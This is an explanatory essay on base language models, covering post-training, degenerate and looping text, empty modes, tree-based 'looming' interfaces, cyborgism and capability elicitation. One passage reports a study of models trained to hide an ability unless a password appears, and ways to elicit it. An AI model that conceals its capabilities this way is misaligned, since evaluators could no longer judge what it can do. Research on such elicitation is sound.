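$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

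P is a program that can use the model. It may contain a prompt, examples for further training or changes to the weights, and len(P) is its length in bits. The researchers compressed each prompt with the model's probabilities, so a prompt to which the model assigns high probability adds few bits.

On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, none of the three models scored above 29.6% without help, but a program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the larger Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. Among the shortest programs, few-shot prompts and URIAL-style prompts generally did best, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues call the gains modest. Larger gains required training data or changes to the weights.

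Post-training made strong performance much easier to reach. The smaller Olmo 3 base model needed about 5 million bits to get its best GSM8K score, 67.6%. After post-training, adding more than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. Post-training also raised the best score any program achieved with SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on a test of following precise instructions. However, both model families were post-trained on data that included training data for these two tests, so the comparison may make the post-trained models look better than they are.

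### Is post-training only a change of style?

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues got good results by training a base model on only 1,000 examples. They then proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", while later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people.

URIAL and the experiments with answers alone support the claim that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. A prompt of 671 words can't contain the facts needed to answer a thousand varied requests, and rules for 15 specific words contain hardly any facts.

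Critics have objected that a model which already had a capability should reach its best performance after a few examples, but on many tasks performance keeps rising with much more training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis should claim only that short programs can reach high scores on many difficult tasks, not the best possible scores. This claim is sensible and their results support it, but it is weaker than the claim that post-training changes only style. They concede that they have no principled way to decide how short the programs or how high the scores must be.

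Post-training also changes how the network processes information, not just its tone. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. In one test, the models judged whether statements were true, including negated ones (such as "Paris is not in Italy"). Simple classifiers could identify true statements from every model's internal activations almost perfectly, but several base models didn't use that information in their answers until they were post-trained.

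Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. On average, it made their answers worse at separating the two, although the activations again contained the information. In the two models that Laubrock could follow through each stage of training, this change came from weights in the early layers. He considers his results on the models' representation of the text largely consistent with the hypothesis. But post-training also changed whether the models answered "true" or "false", which is not a matter of style.

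Pretraining seems to supply most of the knowledge, but post-training changes more than style. It also affects whether the model uses what it knows, handles follow-up questions and gives good answers under ordinary sampling. A better prompt might still achieve some of this. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that their program lengths are only upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

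## Why does a base model's text drift, repeat itself or break down?

Even after a good prompt, a base model's text often goes wrong within a few hundred tokens. Always choosing the most likely token tends to get the text stuck in a loop, while sampling from the model's full probability distribution tends to make it incoherent. This is puzzling because one would expect a good model's most likely text to be good and its samples to look like ordinary human writing.

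Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, measured both failures in GPT-2 Large, a base model. For each method of choosing tokens, they had the model write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens from the openings of web documents, and counted how many ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

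| How the program chose tokens | Texts ending in a loop | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 drafts | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| (Human text) | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Beam search extends several drafts at once and keeps the most probable ones. Its texts loop less often, partly because they are shorter. Given a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search with 32 drafts kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Plain sampling produced text that described the unicorns as cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" that say "Lunch, marge."

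Human text lies between the two extremes. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious, so real writing rarely stays highly predictable for long. They proposed top-p in this paper, under the name nucleus sampling, and it came closest to human text on perplexity. But one of their top-p samples, about stranded whales, still drifted into writing about birds.

### Why bad tokens get any probability

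Pretraining penalises a model by $-\log p$ for each real token, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is therefore large when the model gave a real token almost no probability. Probability given to nonsense increases the penalty only by leaving slightly less for the real tokens.

Suppose that a model puts 0.5% of its probability at each step on tokens that no writer would use there. This multiplies the probability of every real token by 0.995, which raises the loss by 0.005 nats per token. Suppose that another model puts no probability on such tokens but gives a probability of 1 in 100,000 to a good word that occurs one time in 1,000. That raises the loss by 4.6 nats whenever the word occurs, or 0.0046 nats per token on average. The two mistakes have about the same effect, and most contexts allow many rare words that a model could underestimate in this way. A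 model that can't tell rare good tokens from bad ones therefore gets a lower loss by giving some probability to both.

*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that a language model's last step, the softmax, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, however unrealistic the token is.

A probability of 0.5% sounds harmless, but the program draws a token hundreds of times. If the bad tokens have that probability at every step, the chance of avoiding them throughout a 400-token continuation is

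$$0.995^{400} \approx 0.13$$

and the first one comes after about 200 tokens on average. Cutting their probability to 0.05% raises the chance of a clean 400-token text to 82%, but only 37% of 2,000-token texts would be clean.

Top-p and similar methods cut off this tail. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that discarding all tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token really could have come next. This guarantee is modest, because a token that could have come next may still be a very strange choice. The cut also removes rare words that a person might have used.

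Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether larger models make fewer such errors, mainly using base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They compared a model's average $-\log p$ on human text with its average uncertainty, or entropy, while generating its own text. If the model matched human writing exactly, the two would be equal at every step.

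On human text, the average stayed flat or fell slightly as the document went on, but when the models wrote the text, their uncertainty kept growing over lengths of up to 1,024 tokens. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already found this kind of drift in GPT-2. Increasing model size helped very little with prose. On Wikipedia articles and stories, the gap shrank roughly as the number of parameters to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger would have a gap only 11% smaller. On programming problems, the power was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would halve the gap.

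Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a toy model in which the text derails as soon as the program draws a token that occurred only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, then after training on m tokens the chance of drawing such a token is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

For their code, α is about 1.5, so eight times as much data halves the chance. For ordinary prose, α is close to 1 and the exponent is close to zero, because more text keeps bringing in new rare words. The measured exponents are close to these predictions, but with only three datasets, the match could be partly luck.

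### When an error becomes evidence

A bad token makes later errors more likely because it stays in the text as evidence about the source. Suppose a text has a 90% chance of coming from a careful writer, who makes a slip in 1% of sentences, and a 10% chance of coming from a careless one, who makes a slip in 10%. The chance of a slip in the first sentence is then 1.9%. If one occurs, the probability that the writer is careless rises to 53% by Bayes' rule, and the chance of a slip in the next sentence rises to 5.7%. After a second slip, the chance of another in the following sentence is 9.3%.

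This alone wouldn't make a perfect model's texts get worse with length. Some samples would turn out careless, as some human texts do, but across all samples the rate of slips would stay at 1.9% in every sentence. The decline comes from errors that neither writer would have made. If the program draws a nonsense token from the tail of the distribution and the model treats it as a human slip, the model wrongly judges the careless writer more likely, and more slips follow.

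In pretraining, a model predicts each token from the human-written text before it, but in use it has to continue its own output, which it was not trained to do. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If it is a serious problem, errors should build up as the text gets longer.

The growing uncertainty that Cao and colleagues measured fits that prediction, as does the perplexity of GPT-2's plain samples, which was nearly twice that of human text. Holtzman and colleagues say the model was "confusing itself" with unlikely tokens that made it hard to return to normal writing.

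*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), however, found that the mismatch lowered quality only to a limited extent, and that the loss didn't grow as the text got longer. The models often recovered from a distorted beginning, and the paper concludes that exposure bias may be overestimated.

The share of texts that are derailed at any point depends heavily on how often they recover. With a 0.5% chance of derailing at each token and no recovery, 87% of texts have derailed by the 400th token. If a derailed text also has a 5% chance of recovering at each token, the share levels off at about 9%. The toy model of Cao and colleagues assumes no recovery, which is surely too pessimistic for real models. But their measurements cover larger models than GPT-2 and still show the gap growing, so recovery is probably incomplete.

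None of these results shows that a model continues as a worse writer would after a mistake. Its uncertainty would also grow if it could no longer tell what kind of document it was continuing. The Codex experiment is better evidence that a model imitates a worse writer, because the faulty context made its new code worse.

According to Cao and colleagues, today's chat models can produce long, coherent texts even though the underlying problem has hardly improved, because instruction tuning reduces the uncertainty, as lowering the temperature does. Both also make the model worse at predicting human text, so the more stable text is also somewhat less varied.

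### How a loop feeds itself

Greedy decoding never draws from the tail, so its failures need another explanation. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model describing a crater on the Moon writes one reasonable sentence, then repeats "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over.

To study this, they trained a base model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia text. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times in the prompt and measured the probability the model gave to the sentence's tokens in each repeat. They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens.

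One earlier copy of a sentence was enough to raise the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. With further copies, the average probability rose almost continuously until it reached a ceiling. The effect was stronger for sentences that were already likely before any repetition, which helps explain why greedy decoding, which produces such sentences, is the most prone to repetition. The effect also occurred with sequences of random tokens. Holtzman and colleagues had found the same feedback in GPT-2 for the vast majority of phrases they tried.

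Sampling escapes repetition more easily than greedy decoding, as an invented example shows. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a 0.9 probability of being copied, sampling will repeat the whole sentence with a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Greedy decoding will repeat it every time, because the copied token is always the most probable. For sampling to repeat the sentence nine times out of ten, each token needs a probability of about 0.99. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about the evidence for self-recovery, which came from sampled text. Once a random draw changes the sentence, there is no longer a matching context to copy from.

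Once a model is in a loop, it may be reasonable for it to predict more repetition. In the Wikipedia collection, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before. But if a document has already repeated a sentence ten times, it could be a song, a spam page or the output of a broken program, and an eleventh copy is quite likely. If so, the model's mistake is mostly in the first repeat or two, where it gives copying a higher probability than human writing justifies.

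Xu and colleagues reduced repetition by training the model on artificially repeated text and penalising it unless each token became less likely from one copy to the next. The share of duplicate sentences in its greedy output fell from 14.5% to 2.85%, compared with 0.01% in human text, and the model became slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes repetition loops partly to induction heads, which find an earlier passage matching the current one and raise the probability of whatever came next there. Units downstream amplify this copying signal, and a loop can start when the induction heads outweigh the rest of the network. The survey also cites evidence that few-shot prompting depends on the same heads, so removing them to prevent loops would damage a base model's ability to learn from examples.

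The survey reports a second mechanism, which appears much earlier in training and can occur without repetition in the prompt. The model's attention collapses onto tokens with little content, such as line breaks, and the model starts to repeat itself as a kind of fallback.

Researchers haven't settled how much loops come from the training data and how much from the network. According to Vera Zúñiga's *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), Li and colleagues made the best case for the data in 2023. They trained GPT-2 on text sorted by how repetitive it was, and the more repetitive text produced more repetitive models. Making the models ignore repeated words during training reduced the repetition.

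Vera Zúñiga's own test suggests that training data isn't the only cause of repetition. He gave 17 pretrained models two random tokens, had each model add its likeliest next token, and repeated this step with only the last two tokens as context. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters ended up repeating one token forever from 46% of the starting pairs. Mamba, a model of similar size trained on the same text collection but with a different kind of network, did so from 1%. GPT-Neo, a transformer like Pythia trained on that same collection, also did so rarely.

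Larger Pythia and GPT-Neo models mostly arrived at the same token, a line break. In Pythia, the most likely token after a line break was another line break, while in GPT-Neo it was a different token. But the test is very artificial. With 16 tokens of context instead of two, four of the six models tested no longer got stuck on a single token, so the result may be weak evidence about loops in ordinary text.

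### Why the likeliest text may be empty

Greedy decoding doesn't generally find the most likely complete text, known as the mode. A more thorough search can give a worse result. When Holtzman and colleagues ran beam search with 64 or more drafts at a time, GPT-2 usually stopped immediately and wrote nothing.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) used an exact search to find the mode, the single most probable output, for 1,000 instructions. For LLaMA-7B, a base model, the mode was an empty text 70.7% of the time. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions, it was empty 16% and 7.7% of the time. When LLaMA's mode wasn't empty, it often repeated the prompt. Most of the prompts with a non-empty mode asked for a fact with only one answer.

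This follows from how probabilities multiply. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the text at once. A particular answer of 100 tokens, with an average probability of 0.8 per token, has a probability of about 0.0000000002. The empty text is about five million times as likely as that answer, but the program will sample it only about once in a thousand attempts, because the rest of the probability is spread over an enormous number of different answers.

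Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfect model can have a useless mode. Suppose that a paper has $2^{100}$ equally good possible abstracts, and that a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. A bad text becomes the mode as soon as

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{10} > \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{2^{100}}$$

which happens when ε is above about $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model must have a bad text as its mode, though anyone sampling from it would see one only once in a trillion texts. For a short sentence with 20 good translations, a third of the examples would have to be bad before this happened.

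Sampling is vulnerable to the opposite kind of noise. If people misspell one word in ten, a sampled story of 100 words will contain ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 such stories will have none. (Yoshida and colleagues put the chance of a clean story at $10^{-100}$, but that is the chance that every word is wrong.) The mode would still have no errors, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not.

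The argument shows that a bad mode doesn't prove a model is bad, but it can't show that LLaMA's empty modes come from noise alone. Yoshida and colleagues also searched a translation model and a small story model for the most likely text of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens. If the length was enough for a complete sentence, the result was nearly always fluent. The models could produce good text, but they gave the empty text a higher probability. A model's mode is therefore a poor guide to what it usually writes, especially for open-ended prompts.

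### What models write when the prompt says almost nothing

An almost empty prompt gives the model very little evidence about the source, so it falls back on whatever it has learned is most common. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 texts that sixteen models generated from prompts such as "Actually,", "Let's think step by step." or a single punctuation mark. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

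All sixteen models had been post-trained to follow instructions, to reason, or both, so none was a base model. But Kwon and Zou left out the markers that normally surround a user's message, so the models continued plain text.

The four model families differed in what they wrote. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time. Llama wrote the most literature, at 9.1%, and DeepSeek the most religious text, at 4.6%. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect this is because its training data contained a lot of exam material.

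These shares can't be read as the make-up of the pretraining data, because post-training on mathematics and code could have produced much of GPT-OSS's output. Without its base version, we can't separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining. The prompts weren't entirely neutral either. Openings such as "This study analyzes" led to more text about medicine and biology than the others did, as one would expect if even three words are evidence of the source.

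Loops also appeared in these texts, despite the post-training and the use of top-p. Kwon and Zou looked for phrases of at least ten characters that occurred five or more times in a row and took up at least 5% of the text. They found such loops in 6.8% of the texts, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. More than 96% of the loops continued until the token limit. Kwon and Zou's definition leaves out brief loops, but it still seems that a model rarely stops once it has started repeating itself, even with sampling.

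Some of the repeated phrases clearly came from the models' training as assistants. More than a quarter of the looping texts from Qwen and GPT-OSS contained polite formulas such as "let me know" or "feel free to". In one GPT-OSS example, the output repeats thanks, replies of "you're welcome" and wishes for a fantastic day, all addressed to the model itself.

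## What does a person add by choosing among continuations?

A person who reads a base model's output as it appears can remove a loop or a wrong turn before it spoils the rest. In looming, the person picks one of several short continuations, perhaps edits it, and generates again from there. Each choice adds very little information, but the effects multiply, so many choices together can produce a text that the model would almost never write unaided.

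Choosing also changes the model's evidence about the source of the text. In the earlier example of the careful and careless writers, a slip in the first sentence raised the probability of the careless writer from 10% to 53%. If the user replaces that sentence with one that has no slip, the probability falls to about 9%, and after ten clean sentences it is about 4%. The model then produces fewer slips for the user to remove. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), an introduction to the practice, calls this implicit conditioning, because the user's choices affect the model only through the text they leave in its context.

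### From a retry button to a tree

In the summer of 2020, most people who wanted to try GPT-3 had to play AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the player types an action and a model continues the story. Players had to switch on "Dragon" mode in the settings, according to *GPT-3*, a page about ceramics and art. A retry button let players replace the latest continuation with a new one.

One heavy user was janus, a pseudonymous researcher who later wrote *Cyborgism* (2023) with Nicholas Kees. Janus found that a few more tries typically produced a far better continuation than the first. But each retry took about 15 seconds, and the game kept only one version of the story. Janus copied the alternatives into linked documents, then built a web page that ran many games in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. After getting direct access to GPT-3, janus built Loom, which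 stores the whole story as a tree.

*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes an interface for choosing among continuations arranged in a tree. Each node holds a piece of text, and the nodes directly below it hold different ways to continue. Reading from the root down to any node gives a linear text.

They also propose deciding where the tree should branch by sampling different tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. If one token has a probability of 99%, the program will nearly always stop after drawing it, so the tree doesn't fork. Where the probability is spread over many tokens, the program creates several branches. A program that branches at fixed intervals, such as every 20 tokens, will sometimes do so in the middle of a stock phrase, where only one continuation makes sense.

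The public version of Loom can generate any number of continuations from a node. The user can edit a node, split it, merge it with its neighbours or move it elsewhere in the tree. It also works with models running on the user's own computer. In *loom*, socketteer describes this version as experimental and poorly documented.

People were still building such tools in 2026, when *First Cloth* presented the first tree from one called coloom. The tree was made with the base version of GPT-4 and began with "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine,". One branch continued with "working", the most likely next token at about 15%, and became a romance. The other continued with "as", at about 2.3%, and became a story about a boy whose loom grows into a computer. Four samples would include at least one starting with "as" only about 9% of the time.

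### A session step by step

Suppose that someone is writing a story and starts with "The tortoise had outlived three owners, and". They ask for four continuations of about 20 tokens, which might begin like this (the examples are invented):

- "the fourth had started to cough."
- "and three owners, and three owners"
- "here are ten foods that every tortoise loves."
- "nobody could remember who had bought it."

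The second repeats itself, and the third reads like text from a pet website. The user keeps the first, changes "cough" to "forget things", and asks for four more. If all four are bad, the user can ask for another batch, or go back and continue from "nobody could remember" instead.

*The Compleat Cybornaut* suggests generating five to ten continuations near the start, where variety matters most, and fewer than three after a few levels. If the story gets stuck in a boring stretch, the user can raise the number of continuations or the temperature again. Short continuations allow more choices per page, but many services charge for the whole prompt on every request, so the same amount of text costs more when generated in short pieces.

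Janus usually generates fewer than five continuations at a time but sometimes more than 100, and rarely goes further than a paragraph before choosing again. Janus's largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300.

### The arithmetic of choosing

Suppose that a continuation is usable 30% of the time. Without any choice, the probability that ten in a row are usable is

$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.000006$$

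or about six in a million. With four candidates at every step, the chance that at least one is usable is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and the chance that this happens ten times in a row is

$$(1 - 0.7^4)^{10} \approx 0.064$$

or about 6%. The user has read 40 short pieces. If they had instead generated four complete texts of ten steps each, which is also 40 pieces, the chance that even one was usable throughout would be about 1 in 42,000. Choosing at every step is therefore about 2,700 times as likely to succeed as choosing at the end, for the same amount of generated text.

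One choice among n candidates carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so ten choices among four carry up to 20 bits. Each choice among four can make a particular continuation at most four times as likely, so ten choices can make a text at most 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely. The user can therefore reach texts that the model would write once in a million attempts, but has little hope of reaching one that it would write once in a trillion.

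Most of the time, the effect is smaller than this. Let p be the model's distribution over continuations and q the distribution of those the user keeps. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of ln(q/p) over the kept continuations, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the user has a fixed order of preference and always keeps the best of n, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

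The formula comes from giving each continuation a rank u between 0 for the worst and 1 for the best, so that a random sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in between. The best of n samples then has the density $n u^{n-1}$. This is also the ratio q/p, and the average of its logarithm is the right-hand side. If samples can be identical or equally good, the divergence is smaller, so the formula gives an upper limit.

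Choosing among four candidates can shift the model's distribution by at most 1.386 − 0.75, or 0.64 nats. The shift would be the full 1.386 nats if the user could always get a continuation from the best quarter of the model's output, but 32% of the time none of the four samples is that good.

| Candidates per step | Most information per choice | Limit on divergence | One step succeeds | Ten steps succeed |
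| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 nats | 30% | 0.0006% |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.19 nats | 51% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.64 nats | 76% | 6% |
| 8 | 3 bits | 1.20 nats | 94% | 55% |
| 16 | 4 bits | 1.84 nats | 99.7% | 97% |

### Dead ends and going back

The success rates in the table assume that every candidate has the same 30% chance, whatever came before. They are too low if keeping good text makes the next continuation better, as it should when the text is evidence about its source. They are too high if some positions leave little chance of a good continuation.

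Suppose a continuation is usable 60% of the time at half of all positions and never at the other half, so the average is 30%. The chance that at least one of four candidates is usable is then 49%, compared with 76% if the rate were 30% at every position, because extra candidates don't help where no continuation is usable.

A user who can go back doesn't have to accept this. In the example, if all four candidates are bad, there is a 97.5% chance that the position is a dead end, so returning to an earlier fork is better than retrying again. If there are no dead ends, retrying always succeeds eventually, and at a 30% chance of success per continuation, ten steps take about 33 continuations on average. Retrying and going back also remove the 20-bit limit, since the user is no longer choosing among only four candidates at each step.

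### How much of the text is the writer's?

Choosing a continuation can add far less information than typing it. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38 under GPT-2 Large, or about 3.6 bits per token. By that measure, a person who types a 100-token paragraph supplies about 360 bits, while a person who picks it from four candidates supplies at most 2. The choice supplies even less if the other three candidates are plainly broken, because almost anyone would pick the same one.

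Kreminski (2025), in *Endless Forms Most Similar*, calls this problem "the dearth of the author". In ordinary writing, the author of a 1,500-word text makes about 1,500 decisions or more. When a tool expands one sentence into a whole story, it makes nearly all of those decisions, and makes them in much the same way for everyone who types a similar sentence. Choosing among many outputs puts more of the user's intentions into the result, but raising the randomness to add variety doesn't, because the user doesn't control the random numbers.

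Studies of AI writing tools mostly agree with this account. Kreminski cites several that found signs that different people's work becomes more alike when they use the same tool. Others found that writers felt only limited ownership of the resulting text. One of these was a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues, who built CoAuthor to record people writing with GPT-3. Writers reported feeling more ownership with a tool that made fewer of the decisions. Experienced writers often reject suggestions that conflict with their taste, while novices may treat the tool as an authority.

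These findings concern AI writing tools in general, so they can't show how much of the problem remains when a writer chooses from a tree. Choosing adds variety only where writers' tastes differ, and where they agree it might make texts more alike. Suppose a model gives a story a happy ending half the time, and every writer prefers happy endings. Without selection, two writers' endings match 50% of the time. If each writer chooses from four endings, each will nearly always find a happy one, and their endings will match 88% of the time.

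There is little direct evidence on branching interfaces. Reynolds and McDonell had five test users, who together produced the equivalent of thousands of pages. Three of them described a creative freedom they had not imagined before, but flaws in the interface could easily damage users' feeling that the work was theirs. When generating was easy but editing was hard, they became passive and relied almost entirely on the model's text. Reynolds and McDonell responded by making the tree easier to edit and rearrange, and by adding notes that users could keep separate from it.

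### Steering a base model in research

Kees and janus propose using looming for research, especially alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In 2023, OpenAI planned to hand much of this work to AI assistants. Kees and janus object that a base model is a poor assistant because it lacks goals, loses track of what it is doing, has little contact with present reality and behaves erratically. Fixing these faults would turn it into an autonomous agent, which they consider dangerous. They would rather leave the model as it is (a simulator of many kinds of text, in their terms) and have a person supply what it lacks. They call the combination a cyborg and the proposal cyborgism, a word Connor Leahy coined.

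Their argument depends on variance being useful. A company that sells a chatbot worries about its worst answers, but a researcher looking for ideas can throw those away. Suppose one model's ideas average 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The first is better for someone who takes a single idea, but if the scores follow a normal curve, the best of ten ideas averages about 7.5 from the first model and 8.1 from the second. The researcher benefits from this only if they can recognise the best idea, which is much harder for a research proposal than for a line of fiction.

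*The Compleat Cybornaut* makes a related distinction between stories and scientific papers. If a story takes an odd turn, the model can continue as if the author had intended it. But one false claim in a scientific paper may lead the model to continue it as a bad paper. Alignment research is probably mostly like the scientific paper in this respect, although looming could still help with looking for a method or reviewing the literature.

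The most obvious objection to having a person choose among continuations is the labour it takes. In the comments on *Cyborgism*, one critic cites Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If the steps that need a person take up two thirds of the time, even an infinitely fast model could raise the pace by only 50%, and the critic would be surprised by even that much. Another commenter replies that better tools could keep people involved for longer, but concedes that fully automatic systems will eventually do better. This commenter defends cyborgism as safer than using agents, but doesn't show that it can compete with them.

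If people's choices are valuable, developers who want to work at a larger scale may be tempted to record them and train a program to choose instead. Kees and janus recognise that this would recreate the kind of agent they want to avoid. They also worry that researchers trying to make AI more capable would adopt the same tools, and consider this the weakest part of their plan. They suggest avoiding public demonstrations and, if necessary, keeping the tools private, which would also limit how much others could benefit.

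It also isn't clear that the person stays in control. Kees and janus describe the human as the only one steering, but the model writes every option the human sees. A commenter objects that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they have become part of. The reply is that this question arises for any system with a human in it, and that answering it is part of the project. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the human is in control.

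Selection can also lead researchers to find what they were already looking for. As janus got better at steering AI Dungeon, the stories were increasingly about the machine itself. In one, a character described a "Loom of Time", and a later branch produced an operating manual for it. Janus is certain that this couldn't have happened without selection, which kept bringing the story closer to janus's own thoughts. A novelist may want that, but a researcher who keeps the continuations that develop a favourite theory could easily mistake them for independent support.

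Kees and janus acknowledge that most of the evidence for cyborgism is anecdotal. Janus reports that GPT-3 had not directly helped much with alignment research, and that the main benefit was a better understanding of how such models behave.

### What a selected sample shows

A selected text proves that the model can produce such a text with that amount of help, but it doesn't show how often the model does so. Suppose one model writes a good poem half the time and another does so once in a hundred attempts. If somebody generates only one poem and it's good, that favours the first model by 50 to 1. If they generate 300 and publish the best, the first model will certainly have written a good one and the second will have done so 95% of the time, so the published poem hardly helps to tell the two apart.

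Failures can also mislead. *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post comparing story openings from four slightly different prompts, points out that a failure shows only that the prompt didn't work. Its five runs of each prompt are far more informative than one chosen result, but five is still a small sample. A prompt that works 45% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing all five runs.

Some people who publish selected text disclose that they selected it. A note to *language ex machina*, an essay by OpenAI's code-davinci-002, gives the opening prompt and explains that a person curated the essay on Loom and made occasional small edits. Readers of the note know not to treat the essay as typical output, but to judge how unusual it is, they would also need to know how many continuations the person discarded.

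For a text made in Loom, a useful report would give the number of candidates at each step, the places where the writer went back, and any text they wrote or changed, because a single total can mislead. A writer who chose among four candidates at each of ten steps kept ten pieces and discarded 30. If 30% of continuations are usable, the model would complete such a text unaided only about six times in a million, even though the writer kept one piece in four.

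The software can record most of this automatically. Coloom's export includes the whole tree, who or what wrote each part, and the probability of every token the model produced. Even so, *First Cloth* mentions two earlier test runs that later runs overwrote, and only the fragments that someone quoted survive.

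## How much of a base model's ability does ordinary prompting miss?

The writer Gwern Branwen, who experimented heavily with GPT-3 in 2020, concluded that sampling can show that a model has certain knowledge but can't show that it lacks it. A correct proof shows that the model can write one, but a wrong proof may be due to a bad prompt, bad sampling settings or an unlucky draw.

Repeated failures limit how high a model's success rate is likely to be, but only for the prompt and settings tested. If none of n samples succeeds, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n, so 300 failures in a row make a rate above 1% unlikely. Repeating the test with greedy decoding adds no information because the output is always the same. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complains that critics had published failures of this kind as proof of GPT-3's stupidity,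 when sampling several answers and ranking them would nearly always have given the right one.

A good sample proves that a model has an ability only if the answer is hard to reach by luck or from memory. A model that guesses, for example, will get about half of all true-or-false questions right.

### Absent, improbable or not called for

A model that fails may be in one of three situations:

- The ability is absent. GPT-3's wrong product of 1,241 and 123 was probably a failure of this kind.
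- The ability is present but improbable. The right answer might have a probability of 1 in 200 after this prompt, so more samples, or a better way of sampling, will find it.
- The ability is present but not called for. After a beginner's chess moves, a good predictor will mostly write a beginner's next move, and what it needs is a different prompt.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Further training worked best, while few-shot prompts and writing the start of the answer for the model worked moderately well. Someone who had tried only a few ordinary prompts could have concluded that the ability wasn't there.

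The difference between an absent ability and an improbable one is a matter of degree. No token has a probability of zero, so a language model would write any proof if given enough attempts, as would a program that picks tokens at random. In practice, an ability is absent if it is too improbable to appear in any feasible number of attempts.

### Sharpening whole texts instead of single tokens

Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens likelier, but it adjusts only the probabilities of the next token, not those of whole solutions. Suppose a model starts a solution with token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4. If there are ten equally likely ways to finish after A and only one after B, each full solution starting with A has a probability of 0.06, while the one starting with B has a probability of 0.4.

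| First token | Ordinary sampling | Square each token's probability | Square each whole text's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 0.6² = 0.36, or 69% | 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, or 18% |
| B | 40% | 0.4² = 0.16, or 31% | 0.4² = 0.16, or 82% |

Squaring the token probabilities, as a temperature of 0.5 does, favours A. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts favours B, because B leads to the single most likely text. Squaring whole-text probabilities could help with reasoning if wrong steps tend to look plausible but have no likely continuation, while right steps lead to a solution to which the model assigns a high probability.

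Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the sharpened distribution over whole texts the power distribution:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{p(x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^{\alpha}}$$

No program can add up the bottom line for every possible text, so they use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two texts' probabilities. The program writes a draft x, picks a random position in it, and rewrites everything from there on to get a new version x′. It keeps the new version with probability

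$$A = \min\left\{1, \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current draft is x.

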